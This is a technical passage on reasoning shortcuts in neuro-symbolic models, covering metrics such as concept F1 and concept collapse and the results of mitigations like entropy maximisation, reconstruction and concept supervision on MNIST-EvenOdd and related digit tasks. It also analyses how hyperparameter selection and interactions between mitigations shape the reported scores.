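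An average score can also look moderately good when one concept is always wrong. The same team trained networks to predict products from three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The digit 2 appears only beside a 0, so the product is 0 however the network classifies the 2. The semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks had concept F1 scores of 76.1 and 78.1 on this task, but neither ever recognised a 2.

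The concept confusion matrix makes such a failure easy to see. Its rows are true values, its columns are predicted values, and each entry is the share of images with that combination. Correct predictions fall on the diagonal. A relabelling map puts one large off-diagonal entry in each row, while a collapsing map leaves whole columns empty. Ordinary recognition errors appear as small entries spread across a row.

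A matrix for a single concept can hide a systematic mistake. If a network reads both digits at once and swaps left with right, a matrix for the left digit alone looks like random noise. A matrix over complete concept vectors shows the swap, but it grows quickly with the number of concepts. With 21 binary concepts it would have about two million rows, so for driving scenes a separate matrix for the concepts behind each action is more practical.

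### Concept collapse

Concept collapse summarises the empty columns in one number:

$$\mathrm{Cls}=1-\frac{p}{m}$$

Here $p$ is the number of concept values the model uses and $m$ is the number available. A model that uses three of the ten digits scores 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A model that swaps 0 and 1 but reads the other eight digits correctly uses all ten values, so it scores 0 even though it misreads every 0 and every 1.

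This weakness shows up in experiments. When Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the parity of four bits, label F1 was 99 and collapse was 0.01, but concept F1 was only 47. On the Kandinsky task, Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of 0.00 and a concept F1 of 35. A low collapse rules out one type of shortcut but is no evidence against the others.

The value of $p$ is sensitive to noise because rsbench counts a value as used if the model predicts it for even one test image. This may explain an odd result on MNIST-Math, where DeepProbLog had a concept accuracy of 11%, a concept F1 of 3 and a collapse of 0.01. A network that outputs the same digit for every image would have an accuracy of about 10% and a concept F1 of about 2, so these networks probably put most images into very few classes. But the test set contains 2,400 digit images, and just nine stray predictions could lower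 a nearly constant network's collapse from 0.9 to 0. Counting only values that receive, say, at least 1% of the predictions would prevent this.

$m$ also needs a definition. In rsbench it is the number of distinct values that appear in the test set or the predictions. Suppose a network with ten outputs learns MNIST-Half by reading 2 as 5, 3 as 0 and 4 as 1. It predicts only three values, 0, 1 and 5. Its collapse is 0.5 by the rsbench definition, 0.7 if $m$ counts all ten outputs, and 0.4 if $m$ counts only the five true digits.

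One can compute collapse from the predictions alone if $m$ is fixed in advance and every value is known to occur in the test images. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues nevertheless lists the need for concept annotations as a major drawback of all these metrics.

### Changed rules and disagreement between models

Two further tests need no concept labels. One is to keep the trained concept extractor, replace the rules and measure label F1 again. For MNIST-EvenOdd, one can ask for products instead of sums. Shifting a low digit $a$ up and its high partner $b$ down by $d$, as these shortcuts do, preserves the sum but usually not the product:

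$$(a+d)(b-d)=ab+d\,(b-a-d)$$

The product is right only if $d=0$ or if the two digits differ by $d$, in which case the network has swapped them. The even-odd exchange has $d=5$, and no training pair has digits that differ by 5, so it gets all 16 sums right and all 16 products wrong. Testing the original rule on new combinations works in a similar way.

For driving scenes, Bortolotti and colleagues used the ambulance scenario. On SDD-OIA, label F1 fell from 80 to 62 for DeepProbLog and from 82 to 72 for Logic Tensor Networks. DeepProbLog lost more even though its concept F1 was slightly higher, at 49 compared with 46. New rules expose a confusion only if they treat the confused concepts differently. A network that mistakes riders for pedestrians would pass the ambulance test if the vehicle must stop for both. The test also requires correct labels under the new rules, which are available without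 extra annotation in a generated data set but not for real video.

The other test is to train several models to high label accuracy and compare their concepts. If a task has no shortcuts, all models that reach the optimum must agree. If it has many, different runs may learn different ones. Marconato and colleagues suggest measuring the disagreement among $r$ models by the entropy of their average prediction:

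$$H\Big(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}p_j(C\mid x)\Big)$$

If three networks confidently classify the same image as 4, 7 and 9, the entropy of their averaged prediction is log 3, or about 1.10. If all three classify it as 7, the entropy is 0, even if the image shows a 4. Disagreement among well-trained models is good evidence of a shortcut, but agreement is only weak evidence against one. The entropy is also high if each network spreads its probability over the same several digits. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves only the disagreement.

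There is a real risk that runs will agree on a wrong answer, because training does not pick shortcuts at random. Andolfi and Giunchiglia repeated the 2023 mitigation experiments on MNIST-EvenOdd. In four of their seven settings with DeepProbLog, the collapse was 0.70 with a spread of 0.00, so every run used exactly three digits. Only two of the 36 fitting maps do that, one using 3, 5 and 7 and the other 2, 4 and 6. If each run fitted the sums and picked one of these two maps with equal probability, five runs would all agree about 6% of the time. If the runs were spread evenly over all 36 maps, they would almost never all agree. A preference for one of the two maps would make false agreement more common.

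### How selection by label F1 can weaken a mitigation

Most mitigations add a term to the loss, and the way its weight is chosen can easily spoil a comparison. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each mitigation on the digit tasks, while also varying the learning rate. They selected first by the highest label F1 on validation data and then by the lowest mitigation loss. This rule is reasonable because a practitioner without concept labels could follow it.

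However, the rule ranks models first by label F1, the uninformative measure. When the shortcut has already maximised label F1, stronger mitigation cannot raise it but can lower it, because the mitigation term competes with the label loss. For example, entropy maximisation raised the concept F1 of Logic Tensor Networks from 0.3 to 53.9 but lowered their label F1 from 98.1 to 81.9. Strict selection by label F1 would prefer any weaker setting that kept label F1 near 98, even if it left the shortcut intact. The mitigation loss favours stronger settings, but it only affects the choice among candidates with similar label F1. The loss used for this comparison must also exclude the mitigation weight. Otherwise, a penalty of 0.5 at strength 0.1, which contributes 0.05, beats a penalty of 0.1 at strength 10, which contributes 1.

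The clearest case is concept supervision for Logic Tensor Networks. The team found that it interfered with the original training objective, so they gave it a weight of 0.01, a tenth of the lowest value in the grid. At this weight, the concept F1 was 0.2, both for supervision alone and for supervision with reconstruction. These scores are weak evidence about concept supervision at normal weights. When the team added entropy maximisation to supervision, with or without reconstruction, the concept F1 rose above 98. The appendix lists the weight of 0.01 only for the two failures. If the successful runs used a larger weight, that may explain part of the improvement.

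For combinations, the team kept the individual strengths $\eta_i$ from the first search and varied only a joint strength $\lambda$:

$$\ell+\lambda\,(\eta_1M_1+\eta_2M_2+\dots)$$

Here $\ell$ is the framework's own loss and the $M_i$ are the mitigation losses. This saves a lot of computation, since testing every combination of six strengths for three mitigations would require 216 settings. But it fixes the ratios between the strengths. If one mitigation has a strength of 0.01 and another has 1, raising the first to 1 means raising the second to 100. The separate searches may have rejected the ratio that works best for the combination.

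The 2023 selection rule also varied by framework. For the semantic loss, the team chose the runs with the best trade-off between the semantic loss and label prediction, so part of any difference between frameworks could come from selection. The choice of a single run can also mislead. The published confusion matrices show the runs with the highest label F1, including the DeepProbLog run that failed on 7, but other runs with the same mitigations recovered all ten digits.

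Bortolotti and colleagues selected their models by macro F1 on validation data, but do not say whether they computed it on labels or concepts. Their DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks baselines for MNIST-EvenOdd also include an entropy term, with weights of 1 and 10, although the stated search range ends at 2. Treating these scores as results "without mitigation" would underestimate what entropy maximisation adds. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) also put their hyperparameters in an appendix, so the appendices need to be compared before the scores.

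### Selecting with a few concept labels

An alternative is to annotate the concepts in a few validation images and choose the setting with the highest concept F1. This avoids favoring weak mitigations, but it gives concept labels to methods whose main advantage is not needing them.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, very few labels are enough to have a large effect. Imagine a useless mitigation that leaves each run to land on one of the 36 fitting maps at random. Six strengths and five learning rates give 30 runs, and the chance that at least one of them finds the truth is

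$$1-\left(\tfrac{35}{36}\right)^{30}\approx 57\%$$

Two annotated images, a 4 and a 9, are enough to identify that run. The useless mitigation would then appear to work more often than not. Suppose instead that a mitigation removes 34 shortcuts and leaves only the truth and the even-odd exchange, as ideal reconstruction of each digit does. Then some run in the grid will almost certainly be correct, and one annotated image is enough to identify it by ruling out the exchange.

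Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds removes the benefit of picking a lucky run. The choice of strength still depends on concept labels, which is acceptable if the comparison counts them. A method that uses 20 annotated images for selection should be compared with concept supervision that trains on the same 20. Andolfi and Giunchiglia did something similar for training data by pretraining some of their baselines on the labelled images that their prototypes used.

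With only six strengths, one can also avoid the dispute by publishing label F1 and concept F1 at every strength and marking the setting each rule would choose. A single selected score cannot distinguish a mitigation that never works from one that works only at strengths that selecting by label F1 would rule out.

### What a comparison must report

- Label F1 and concept F1 for the same runs, with the number of runs and the spread across seeds.
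- The concept confusion matrix, and which runs it shows.
- Concept collapse, with the definitions of a "used" and an "available" value.
- Label F1 on new combinations or under changed rules, with a description of what changed.
- Every strength tried, the one chosen, and whether it lies at the edge of the grid or outside it.
- The selection rule, including whether "F1" means labels or concepts, and whether it was the same for every framework.
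- The number of concept labels used for training, selection and early stopping.
- Every extra loss term in the baseline.

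## Testing one mitigation at a time

The simplest comparison adds one mitigation to a model and changes nothing else. In their longer 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues did this for disentanglement, reconstruction, entropy maximisation, concept supervision and multi-task learning, each with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. Disentanglement and multi-task learning worked almost perfectly, while reconstruction, entropy maximisation and concept supervision nearly always left the concepts wrong. However, the team tested the mitigations on different tasks, so we can't rank the five from these results.

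### Disentanglement with exhaustive data

In two of the tasks, the parity of three bits (XOR) and standard digit addition, the training set covered every combination of concepts. For XOR, the network received bits instead of images, so it could not fail at recognition. Without disentanglement, a small network with three hidden units processed all three bits together, and for addition, a convolutional network processed both digits as one wide image. The disentangled versions applied one shared network to each bit or digit separately.

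For each framework, the team trained models with new seeds until 30 of them had a likelihood of at least 0.95, then measured how many had learned a shortcut:

| Task | Disentangled | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| XOR | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Digit addition | No | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Digit addition | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

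The 82.9% figure cannot be a share of 30 runs. It fits 29 out of 35, so the team may have kept a few extra runs for the semantic loss.

The likelihood threshold matters because it selects networks with nearly definite concepts. Suppose DeepProbLog gives bit $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being 1. The probability of the correct parity is then at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1+\prod_{i=1}^{3}|1-2p_i|\Big)$$

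For this to reach 0.95, every factor $|1-2p_i|$ must be at least 0.9, so every $p_i$ must lie within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The counting formula applies to such networks, and when all bits share one map $\alpha$, only the correct map remains. The input 000 has parity 0, so $\alpha(0)=0$, and the input 001 has parity 1, so $\alpha(1)=1$. The zeros in the table therefore confirm the theory. They don't show how often training succeeds, because the table omits runs below the threshold.

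The rows without disentanglement are more informative. For digit addition, a network that reads both images together has

$$10^{10}\prod_{n=1}^{9}n^{2n}\approx 4.7\times10^{78}$$

maps that fit the data. If training picked one at random, no run would ever find the truth. Yet one DeepProbLog run in 30 did, and about one semantic loss run in six. A likely reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filters to both halves of the image, so it already treats the two digits somewhat alike.

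Adding reconstruction did not prevent the reasoning shortcut in the XOR task. In their short paper of March 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on all three bits together and added a decoder. The network predicted the parity correctly and its decoder rebuilt the input, but the predicted bits were still wrong. The network had learned a one-to-one relabelling of the eight bit vectors, and 575 such relabellings preserve parity. The mitigation itself failed, because training met both objectives in the combined loss.

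### Three mitigations on MNIST-EvenOdd

Disentanglement removes all shortcuts from standard digit addition, so testing other mitigations on top of it requires a harder task. On MNIST-EvenOdd, 36 maps still fit the data. The 2023 experiments on this task used only disentangled models, with 6,720 training pairs, 1,920 validation pairs, 960 test pairs and ten runs per setting.

Concept supervision covered all the 4s and 9s in the training set. If the 16 training pairs are equally common, that is a quarter of the digit images, or about 3,360 annotations. For reconstruction, the decoder redrew both digits as one wide image, which is slightly weaker in principle than decoding each digit separately. The table gives means and spreads across runs:

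| Mitigation | DeepProbLog: label F1 | DeepProbLog: concept F1 | Semantic loss: label F1 | Semantic loss: concept F1 | Logic Tensor Networks: label F1 | Logic Tensor Networks: concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 ± 4.6 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 99.3 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 ± 1.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 76.3 ± 1.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Entropy maximisation | 98.1 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 99.4 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 81.9 ± 0.5 | 53.9 ± 0.7 |
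| Concept supervision (4 and 9) | 84.9 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 99.3 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 6.2 | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |

Every sum in this task equals 6, 10 or 12. A network that always answered 10 would have a label F1 of 22. One with correct concepts for every digit except 4 would get two of the eight sums wrong and score about 84, provided its wrong answers were never 6, 10 or 12. DeepProbLog's 85.1 without mitigation therefore means that it substantially failed to fit the labels, so its typical run was not a shortcut in the strict sense.

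Seven of the nine settings with a mitigation left concept F1 at 0.2 or below. The semantic loss with concept supervision scored 21.5, but the published confusion matrix shows that the network learned to recognise the annotated digits, 4 and 9, and almost none of the others. A network that recognises those two perfectly and always misreads the other eight, but never as a 4 or 9, has a concept F1 of 20.

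Entropy maximisation with Logic Tensor Networks had a larger effect. In the run with the best label F1, the confusion matrix tended towards the diagonal, though several digits were still wrong. No shortcut on this task scores above 50, so an average of 53.9 over ten similar runs means that the networks were no longer using the shortcuts. However, they had not learned the correct concepts either, and their label F1 fell by 16 points.

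Andolfi and Giunchiglia found the same pattern when they repeated these settings in 2025. Entropy maximisation with Logic Tensor Networks reached a concept F1 of 55, concept supervision with the semantic loss reached 22, and none of the other seven settings exceeded 12. They used the rsbench implementations of the three frameworks, and some of the people who created rsbench also ran the 2023 experiments, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

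### Why a second loss can lower label scores

With a mitigation loss $M$ of strength $\eta$, training minimises $\ell+\eta M$ instead of the label loss $\ell$ alone. If some network minimises both terms, training can still reach the lowest label loss. Otherwise, the minimum of the sum is a compromise between the two terms, and label predictions can get worse even when training finds that minimum.

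Smoothing is a clear case of such a conflict. Suppose it caps the probability of any digit value at 0.9. DeepProbLog can then give the correct sum of two digits a probability of at most 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, however long it trains. The most probable sum may still be correct, so label F1 doesn't have to fall. Marconato and colleagues also note in their 2026 overview that smoothing can prevent a model from reaching the maximum likelihood.

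The entropy penalty can also conflict with the data, as Marconato and colleagues warned in 2023. It conflicts slightly on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the digits 0, 2, 5 and 7 each occur in one of the eight sums and the other six digits each occur in two. If the sums are equally common, each of the four rarer digits makes up 6.25% of the images and each of the other six makes up 12.5%. The true concepts then have a normalised entropy of 0.978 and a penalty of 0.022.

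To lower the penalty, a network would have to shift some probability from common digits to rare ones. Suppose DeepProbLog reads every digit correctly and then moves a small probability $\varepsilon$ from 6 to 0 on every image of a 6. A quarter of the pairs contain a 6, so the average label loss rises by about $\varepsilon/4$. The penalty falls by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{8}\cdot\frac{\log 2}{\log 10}\approx 0.038\,\varepsilon$$

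The shift improves the objective only if $\eta$ is above about 6.6. The true concepts would therefore still be optimal at $\eta = 5$ or below, but not at $\eta = 10$, which the 2023 search included.

Even at a very high strength, this conflict could not explain the concept F1 of 53.9 for Logic Tensor Networks. Making all ten values equally common requires misreading 15% of the digits, which would still leave the concept F1 at about 84. Most of the damage therefore probably came from training that stopped at a poor solution.

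It is even clearer that reconstruction doesn't conflict with the label objective in principle, because the true concepts give correct sums and also specify which digits the decoder should draw. Yet it caused the largest drop, from 98.1 to 76.3 with Logic Tensor Networks. With DeepProbLog the drop was from 85.1 to 79.8, not much more than the spread between runs without mitigation. Marconato and colleagues report that reconstruction interfered with the label objective in all runs of both frameworks, but they don't explain how.

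One plausible explanation follows from the structure of the task. The sums connect the even digits in a chain: 0 with 6, 6 with 4, 4 with 8, and 8 with 2. No single digit can change its value without breaking a sum, so moving from one fitting map to another requires all five to change together. Suppose DeepProbLog is partway between two such maps and gives each even digit its new value with probability $\lambda$ and its old value otherwise. The framework treats the two digits in a pair as independent, so the probability of the correct sum is

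$$\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$$

This falls from 1 to 0.5 at the halfway point and then rises back to 1. In between, the label loss on even pairs increases by up to log 2, or about 0.69. A decoder that must distinguish 0 from 6 may push the network out of a collapsed map and into this region, where both the sums and the digits are wrong. If training stops there, label F1 is low and concept F1 is near zero, as in the table. This is an inference from the equations, and nobody has traced the training runs to confirm it.

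A second loss can also improve label predictions. Entropy maximisation raised DeepProbLog's label F1 from 85.1 to 98.1, perhaps by getting it out of a poor solution early in training. But concept F1 stayed at 0.1, so the network had only become better at its shortcut, which label F1 alone would not reveal.

Label F1 for the semantic loss stayed above 99 throughout. Marconato and colleagues attribute this to the method's separate neural layer for labels. That layer takes the concept extractor's raw scores as input, and these can contain enough information to predict the sum even when the most probable digits are wrong. The stable label scores therefore don't show whether the mitigation and the rules were compatible.

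### Why annotating 4 and 9 was not enough

Together with the training sums, annotations for 4 and 9 rule out every map except the true one, so concept supervision should have solved the task, but it failed in all three frameworks.

The count applies only to networks that minimise both losses, and the trained networks did not. DeepProbLog's label F1 was only 84.9, and in its run with the best label F1 it misread the 4s and 9s, even though every 4 and 9 in the training set was annotated. The network trained with the semantic loss learned the 4s and 9s but misread other digits. Those errors must have violated some of the sums, so the semantic loss cannot have been at its minimum. The experiment with Logic Tensor Networks barely tested the idea, because the team set the supervision weight to 0.01.

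A short calculation shows how DeepProbLog could get stuck. Suppose it has settled on the collapsing map that uses only 3, 5 and 7, in which a 4 counts as a 7. The annotations now push it to read 4 as 4. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to this correct reading, $1-q$ the probability of 7, and $w$ the strength of the supervision. If the other digits stay as they are, each image of a 4 contributes

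$$-\log(1-q)-w\log q$$

to the total loss. The minimum is at $q=w/(1+w)$. At a strength of 0.5, the network still reads 4 as 7 with probability 2/3. At any strength below 1, the wrong reading remains the more probable one.

Changing the prediction for any of the other digits would not lower the loss. The model reads a 6 as a 3, and half of its pairs are with a 4 and half with a 0. Reading it as a 6 would break the sums with 0, and when $w$ is below 1 it would also make the sums with 4 worse. For $w$ between 1 and 2 it would improve the sums with 4, but not by enough to offset the loss on the sums with 0. The same argument holds for 8 and for the odd digits connected to 9. For every $w$ below 2, the collapsed solution is therefore a local optimum. No small change to the predicted probabilities lowers the total loss, although predicting every digit correctly would bring it to zero.

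The calculation assumes that each annotated image counts equally in both losses. It matches the published run if the team chose one of the lower strengths for DeepProbLog, which is plausible because selecting by label F1 favours settings that don't disturb the predicted sums.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's results are further evidence that training stopped early or in the wrong place. With entropy maximisation, their DeepProbLog and semantic loss models used only three of the ten digits. That gives an entropy penalty of at least 1 − log 3/log 10, or about 0.52, compared with 0.022 for the true digits. Since the true digits also fit every sum, they would have had a lower total loss however strongly the penalty was weighted. These runs therefore show how hard the optimum is to reach, but we can learn little from them about what entropy maximisation achieves there.

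Varying the number of annotated digits would help separate the two kinds of failure. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) uses this design on a task about the parity of digit sums, adding annotations for two more digits at each step, starting with 3 and 4. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the count of remaining shortcuts predicts a complete recovery at that first step, because 3 is odd and 4 is even. If concept F1 rose only gradually as more digits were annotated, the obstacle would be training, not the number of remaining shortcuts. Another useful test would start from a network that already reads all the digits correctly and train it with the same losses. If it kept the correct concepts, the failures above would be due to the starting point.

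### Multi-task learning on sums and products

For the multi-task experiment, MNIST-AddMul, Marconato and colleagues used the three pairs from their product task, (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), with 1,680 training examples. The team trained disentangled models to predict the sum, the product or both:

| Training labels | DeepProbLog: label F1 | DeepProbLog: concept F1 | Semantic loss: label F1 | Semantic loss: concept F1 | Logic Tensor Networks: label F1 | Logic Tensor Networks: concept F1 |
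|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 68.1 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Product | 100.0 | 37.6 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 98.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

One can check by hand why the two labels work together. The sums require

$$\alpha(0)+\alpha(1)=1,\qquad \alpha(0)+\alpha(2)=2,\qquad \alpha(1)+\alpha(3)=4$$

From the first equation, $\alpha(0)$ is 0 or 1. If it is 0, the other equations give the true digits. If it is 1, they give the shortcut 0→1, 1→0, 2→1, 3→4. So exactly two maps fit the sums.

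The products require

$$\alpha(0)\,\alpha(1)=0,\qquad \alpha(0)\,\alpha(2)=0,\qquad \alpha(1)\,\alpha(3)=3$$

The last equation implies that $\alpha(1)$ is 1 or 3. Since $\alpha(1)$ isn't 0, the first equation forces $\alpha(0)=0$. The value of $\alpha(2)$ can be any of the ten output values, so there are 2 × 10 = 20 maps. The appendix of the 2023 paper gives 2 × 4 = 8 because it allows only four values for $\alpha(2)$.

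The shortcut for sums turns the pair (0, 2) into (1, 1), so it predicts a product of 1 instead of 0. The joint task therefore excludes this shortcut and leaves only the correct solution.

When trained on sums alone, every framework had a concept F1 of 0, even though only two maps fit the sums and one of them was correct. In the published confusion matrices, all three followed the shortcut on 0, 1 and 2 and also misclassified 3. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks learned most of the shortcut but not all of it, so they didn't fit all the sums. Their label F1 scores were very close to those of a network that always fails on (1, 3) and is always right on the other two pairs, which would score about 67.

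Adding products fixed both the concepts and the labels, possibly because the network quickly learns to recognise 0 from the product labels. Even DeepProbLog, which misread all the other digits when trained on products alone, recognised the 0s. Once 0 is correct, the sums determine 1 and 2, and then 3, so the network can learn the digits step by step. In MNIST-EvenOdd, by contrast, the annotations for 4 and 9 conflict with the sums until the network also changes how it reads several other digits.

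### The price of a second task

These are the best concept scores for any mitigation the team added alone, but they don't show that multi-task learning is the best single remedy. The team did not try it on MNIST-EvenOdd, and did not try reconstruction, entropy maximisation or concept supervision on MNIST-AddMul. MNIST-AddMul, with four digits and two fitting maps for the sums, is also a much easier task than MNIST-EvenOdd, with ten digits and 36 fitting maps.

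The second label also carries a lot of information. If two digits have sum $s$ and product $p$, they are the solutions of $t^2-st+p=0$, namely

$$t=\frac{s\pm\sqrt{s^2-4p}}{2}$$

For $s=4$ and $p=3$, this gives 1 and 3. Labelling an image pair with both its sum and its product therefore reveals both digits, but not which image shows which digit. In MNIST-AddMul, the overlap between pairs reveals that too, since 0 is the only digit that (0, 1) and (0, 2) share. This is nearly full concept supervision for every training example, while the supervision in MNIST-EvenOdd covered only two digits.

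Something similar can happen in the driving example if the second task is to predict the ambulance's decision in an emergency. The correct label is then "stop" exactly when there is a pedestrian, so collecting it takes as much work as annotating pedestrians directly. Multi-task learning has the greatest advantage when labels for a second task already exist.

A label with less information is cheaper but may leave shortcuts, as "greater than" does in the two-pair example from the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues. With ten output values, one can count how many maps survive each choice of labels:

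| Labels | Maps that fit (4, 5) and (3, 2) |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum and "greater than" | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

The sum alone allows ten readings of (4, 5) and six of (3, 2). Adding the comparison reduces these to five and three. Adding the product instead leaves two readings of each pair, since the product doesn't depend on the order of the digits.

The value of a second task also depends on the training data. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the same yes-or-no comparison would remove 34 of the 35 shortcuts. Those shortcuts raise the low digit in each pair and lower the high one by $d$, so they preserve the order only if the two digits differ by more than $2d$. The pair (4, 6) differs by 2, which forces $d=0$ for the even digits. The closest odd pairs, (1, 5) and (3, 7), differ by 4, which still allows $d=1$. The remaining shortcut keeps the even digits correct and maps 1,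 3, 5, 7 and 9 to 2, 4, 4, 6 and 8. The product would remove this one too.

Such a task is easy to find with digits but can be difficult to find elsewhere. The overview points out that every task needs labels and that it may not be obvious how to construct a natural task that is sure to remove all the shortcuts. Even when a count shows that a second task would leave only the correct map, only training can show whether the network finds it. MNIST-EvenOdd with sums and comparisons, or sums and products, would be a good test, because concept supervision on 4 and 9 has already failed there even though it ruled out every map except the correct one.

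## Combining mitigations and checking for interactions

Alone, none of the three mitigations tested on MNIST-EvenOdd gave correct concepts. In the same 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues also trained every combination of the three, again with disentangled models and ten runs per setting:

| Mitigations | DeepProbLog: label F1 | DeepProbLog: concept F1 | Semantic loss: label F1 | Semantic loss: concept F1 | Logic Tensor Networks: label F1 | Logic Tensor Networks: concept F1 |
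|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction + entropy | 75.4 ± 0.4 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 99.6 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 97.9 ± 2.3 | 38.1 ± 16.7 |
| Reconstruction + supervision | 84.0 ± 2.2 | 1.9 ± 4.4 | 99.3 ± 0.2 | 61.5 ± 7.8 | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |
| Entropy + supervision | 91.9 ± 3.5 | 88.0 ± 6.3 | 99.4 ± 0.2 | 41.5 ± 8.2 | 98.2 ± 0.2 | 98.6 ± 0.1 |
| All three | 95.4 ± 0.4 | 96.2 ± 0.2 | 99.5 ± 0.2 | 47.2 ± 9.8 | 98.1 ± 0.3 | 98.5 ± 0.2 |

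Four of these twelve settings reached a concept F1 of 88 or more, and all four include both entropy maximisation and concept supervision. With the semantic loss, concept F1 never exceeded 61.5, and supervision worked best when combined with reconstruction.

Someone without concept labels could easily miss the good combinations. With DeepProbLog, entropy maximisation alone had a label F1 of 98.1, higher than any combination, but its concept F1 was 0.1. Testing the mitigations one at a time would not have revealed the good combinations either, because each of the three left DeepProbLog's concept F1 at 0.1, and a search that dropped mitigations with no effect of their own would have dropped them all.

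### Interactions as arithmetic

Two mitigations interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Let $F_A$ and $F_B$ be the average scores with each mitigation alone, $F_{AB}$ the score with both, and $F_0$ the score with neither. The interaction is the combined gain minus the sum of the single gains:

$$I=(F_{AB}-F_0)-(F_A-F_0)-(F_B-F_0)=F_{AB}-F_A-F_B+F_0$$

For entropy maximisation and supervision with DeepProbLog, the combined gain is 88.0 − 0.1 = 87.9 and both single gains are zero, so the interaction is 87.9. With Logic Tensor Networks, the combined gain is 98.3, entropy maximisation alone gains 53.6 and supervision alone loses 0.1, which gives 44.8. The same calculation for every pair gives:

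| Pair | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and supervision | +87.9 | +20.1 | +44.8 |
| Reconstruction and supervision | +1.8 | +40.1 | +0.3 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | +0.1 | +0.1 | −15.5 |

If the published spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of an interaction is the square root of the sum of the four squared spreads, divided by $\sqrt{10}$. The interactions of 87.9 and −15.5 have standard errors of about 2 and about 5, so both are probably real. The interaction of 1.8 has a standard error of 1.4 and could come from a single run with a concept F1 of about 14.

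The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Concept F1 cannot exceed 100, so adding a second mitigation to entropy maximisation could raise the score of Logic Tensor Networks by at most 46.1 points. If we instead count the runs with a concept F1 above 95, the interaction of −15.5 becomes zero, because given the published averages and spreads, no run of Logic Tensor Networks could have passed 95 with reconstruction, entropy maximisation or both.

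Results for pairs of mitigations do not reliably predict the effect of adding a third. With the semantic loss, adding reconstruction to supervision gained 40.0 points, and adding entropy maximisation to supervision gained 20.0. If these gains added up, all three mitigations together would score 81.5, but they scored 47.2, which is lower than reconstruction and supervision without entropy maximisation. With DeepProbLog, reconstruction had almost no effect alone or with either one of the other two mitigations, but adding it to both raised concept F1 from 88.0 to 96.2 and cut the spread from 6.3 to 0.2.

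### Why entropy and supervision may need each other

Counting shortcuts cannot explain the large interaction, because annotating 4 and 9 already leaves only the correct map, and entropy maximisation has no shortcut left to remove. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues point out that the counting theory covers combined mitigations only at the optimum of the training objective. At that optimum, the effects can multiply. For three-bit XOR with an unrestricted network, ideal reconstruction divides the number of fitting maps by about 114, one annotated vector per label divides it by 16, and the two together divide it by 1,820.

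The interaction on MNIST-EvenOdd therefore probably comes from the path training takes. Plausibly, entropy maximisation pushes the network off the few digits it has collapsed onto, and supervision then determines which digit is which. Nobody has traced the runs to confirm this, but a small calculation shows how it could work.

Suppose DeepProbLog has collapsed onto 3, 5 and 7, so that it reads a 6 as a 3. Let $w$ be the strength of supervision and $\eta$ the strength of the entropy penalty. Now let the network give the unused value 6 a little probability on images of a 6, and let $m$ be the resulting share of that value among all its predictions. To first order, the label loss rises by $(2-w)\,m$, assuming that the network reads the 4s as the supervision and label losses dictate. The entropy penalty falls, and it falls infinitely steeply at $m=0$, because that is how $-m\log m$ behaves near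 zero. So even a very weak penalty moves some probability to the unused value. The two effects balance when

$$\frac{m}{\tfrac{3}{8}-m}\approx 10^{-(2-w)/\eta}$$

where 3/8 is the share of images that the network originally reads as 3. At $\eta=0.5$ without supervision, the network reads a 6 correctly with a probability of about 0.03%. With supervision at $w=1$, the probability is about 3%. Supervision without the entropy penalty leaves it at zero, as long as $w$ is below 2.

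The entropy penalty alone does not favour the correct reading. Without supervision, reassigning images of a 0, a 1 or a 5 to the value 6 gives the same loss as reassigning images of a 6. With supervision, reassigning the images of a 6 gives the lowest loss, because a correctly read 4 needs a 6 to make 10. The same applies to 8 and 1. Once the network reads 6 and 8 correctly, the sums determine 0 and 2.

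A probability of 3% is still far from a correct reading, so the calculation shows only the direction in which the two losses push. It does fit one detail of the published confusion matrices, where the DeepProbLog run shown for this pair failed only on 7, one of the four digits that never appear beside an annotated digit. A direct test would be to switch off the entropy penalty partway through training. If the concepts stayed correct, that would mean the network needed the penalty only to escape the collapse.

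Reconstruction may have played the same role with the semantic loss. The published matrix for reconstruction with supervision has six correct digits, compared with two for supervision alone. We can learn little from the matching score of 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks because the supervision weight was very low.

### When adding a mitigation lowers the score

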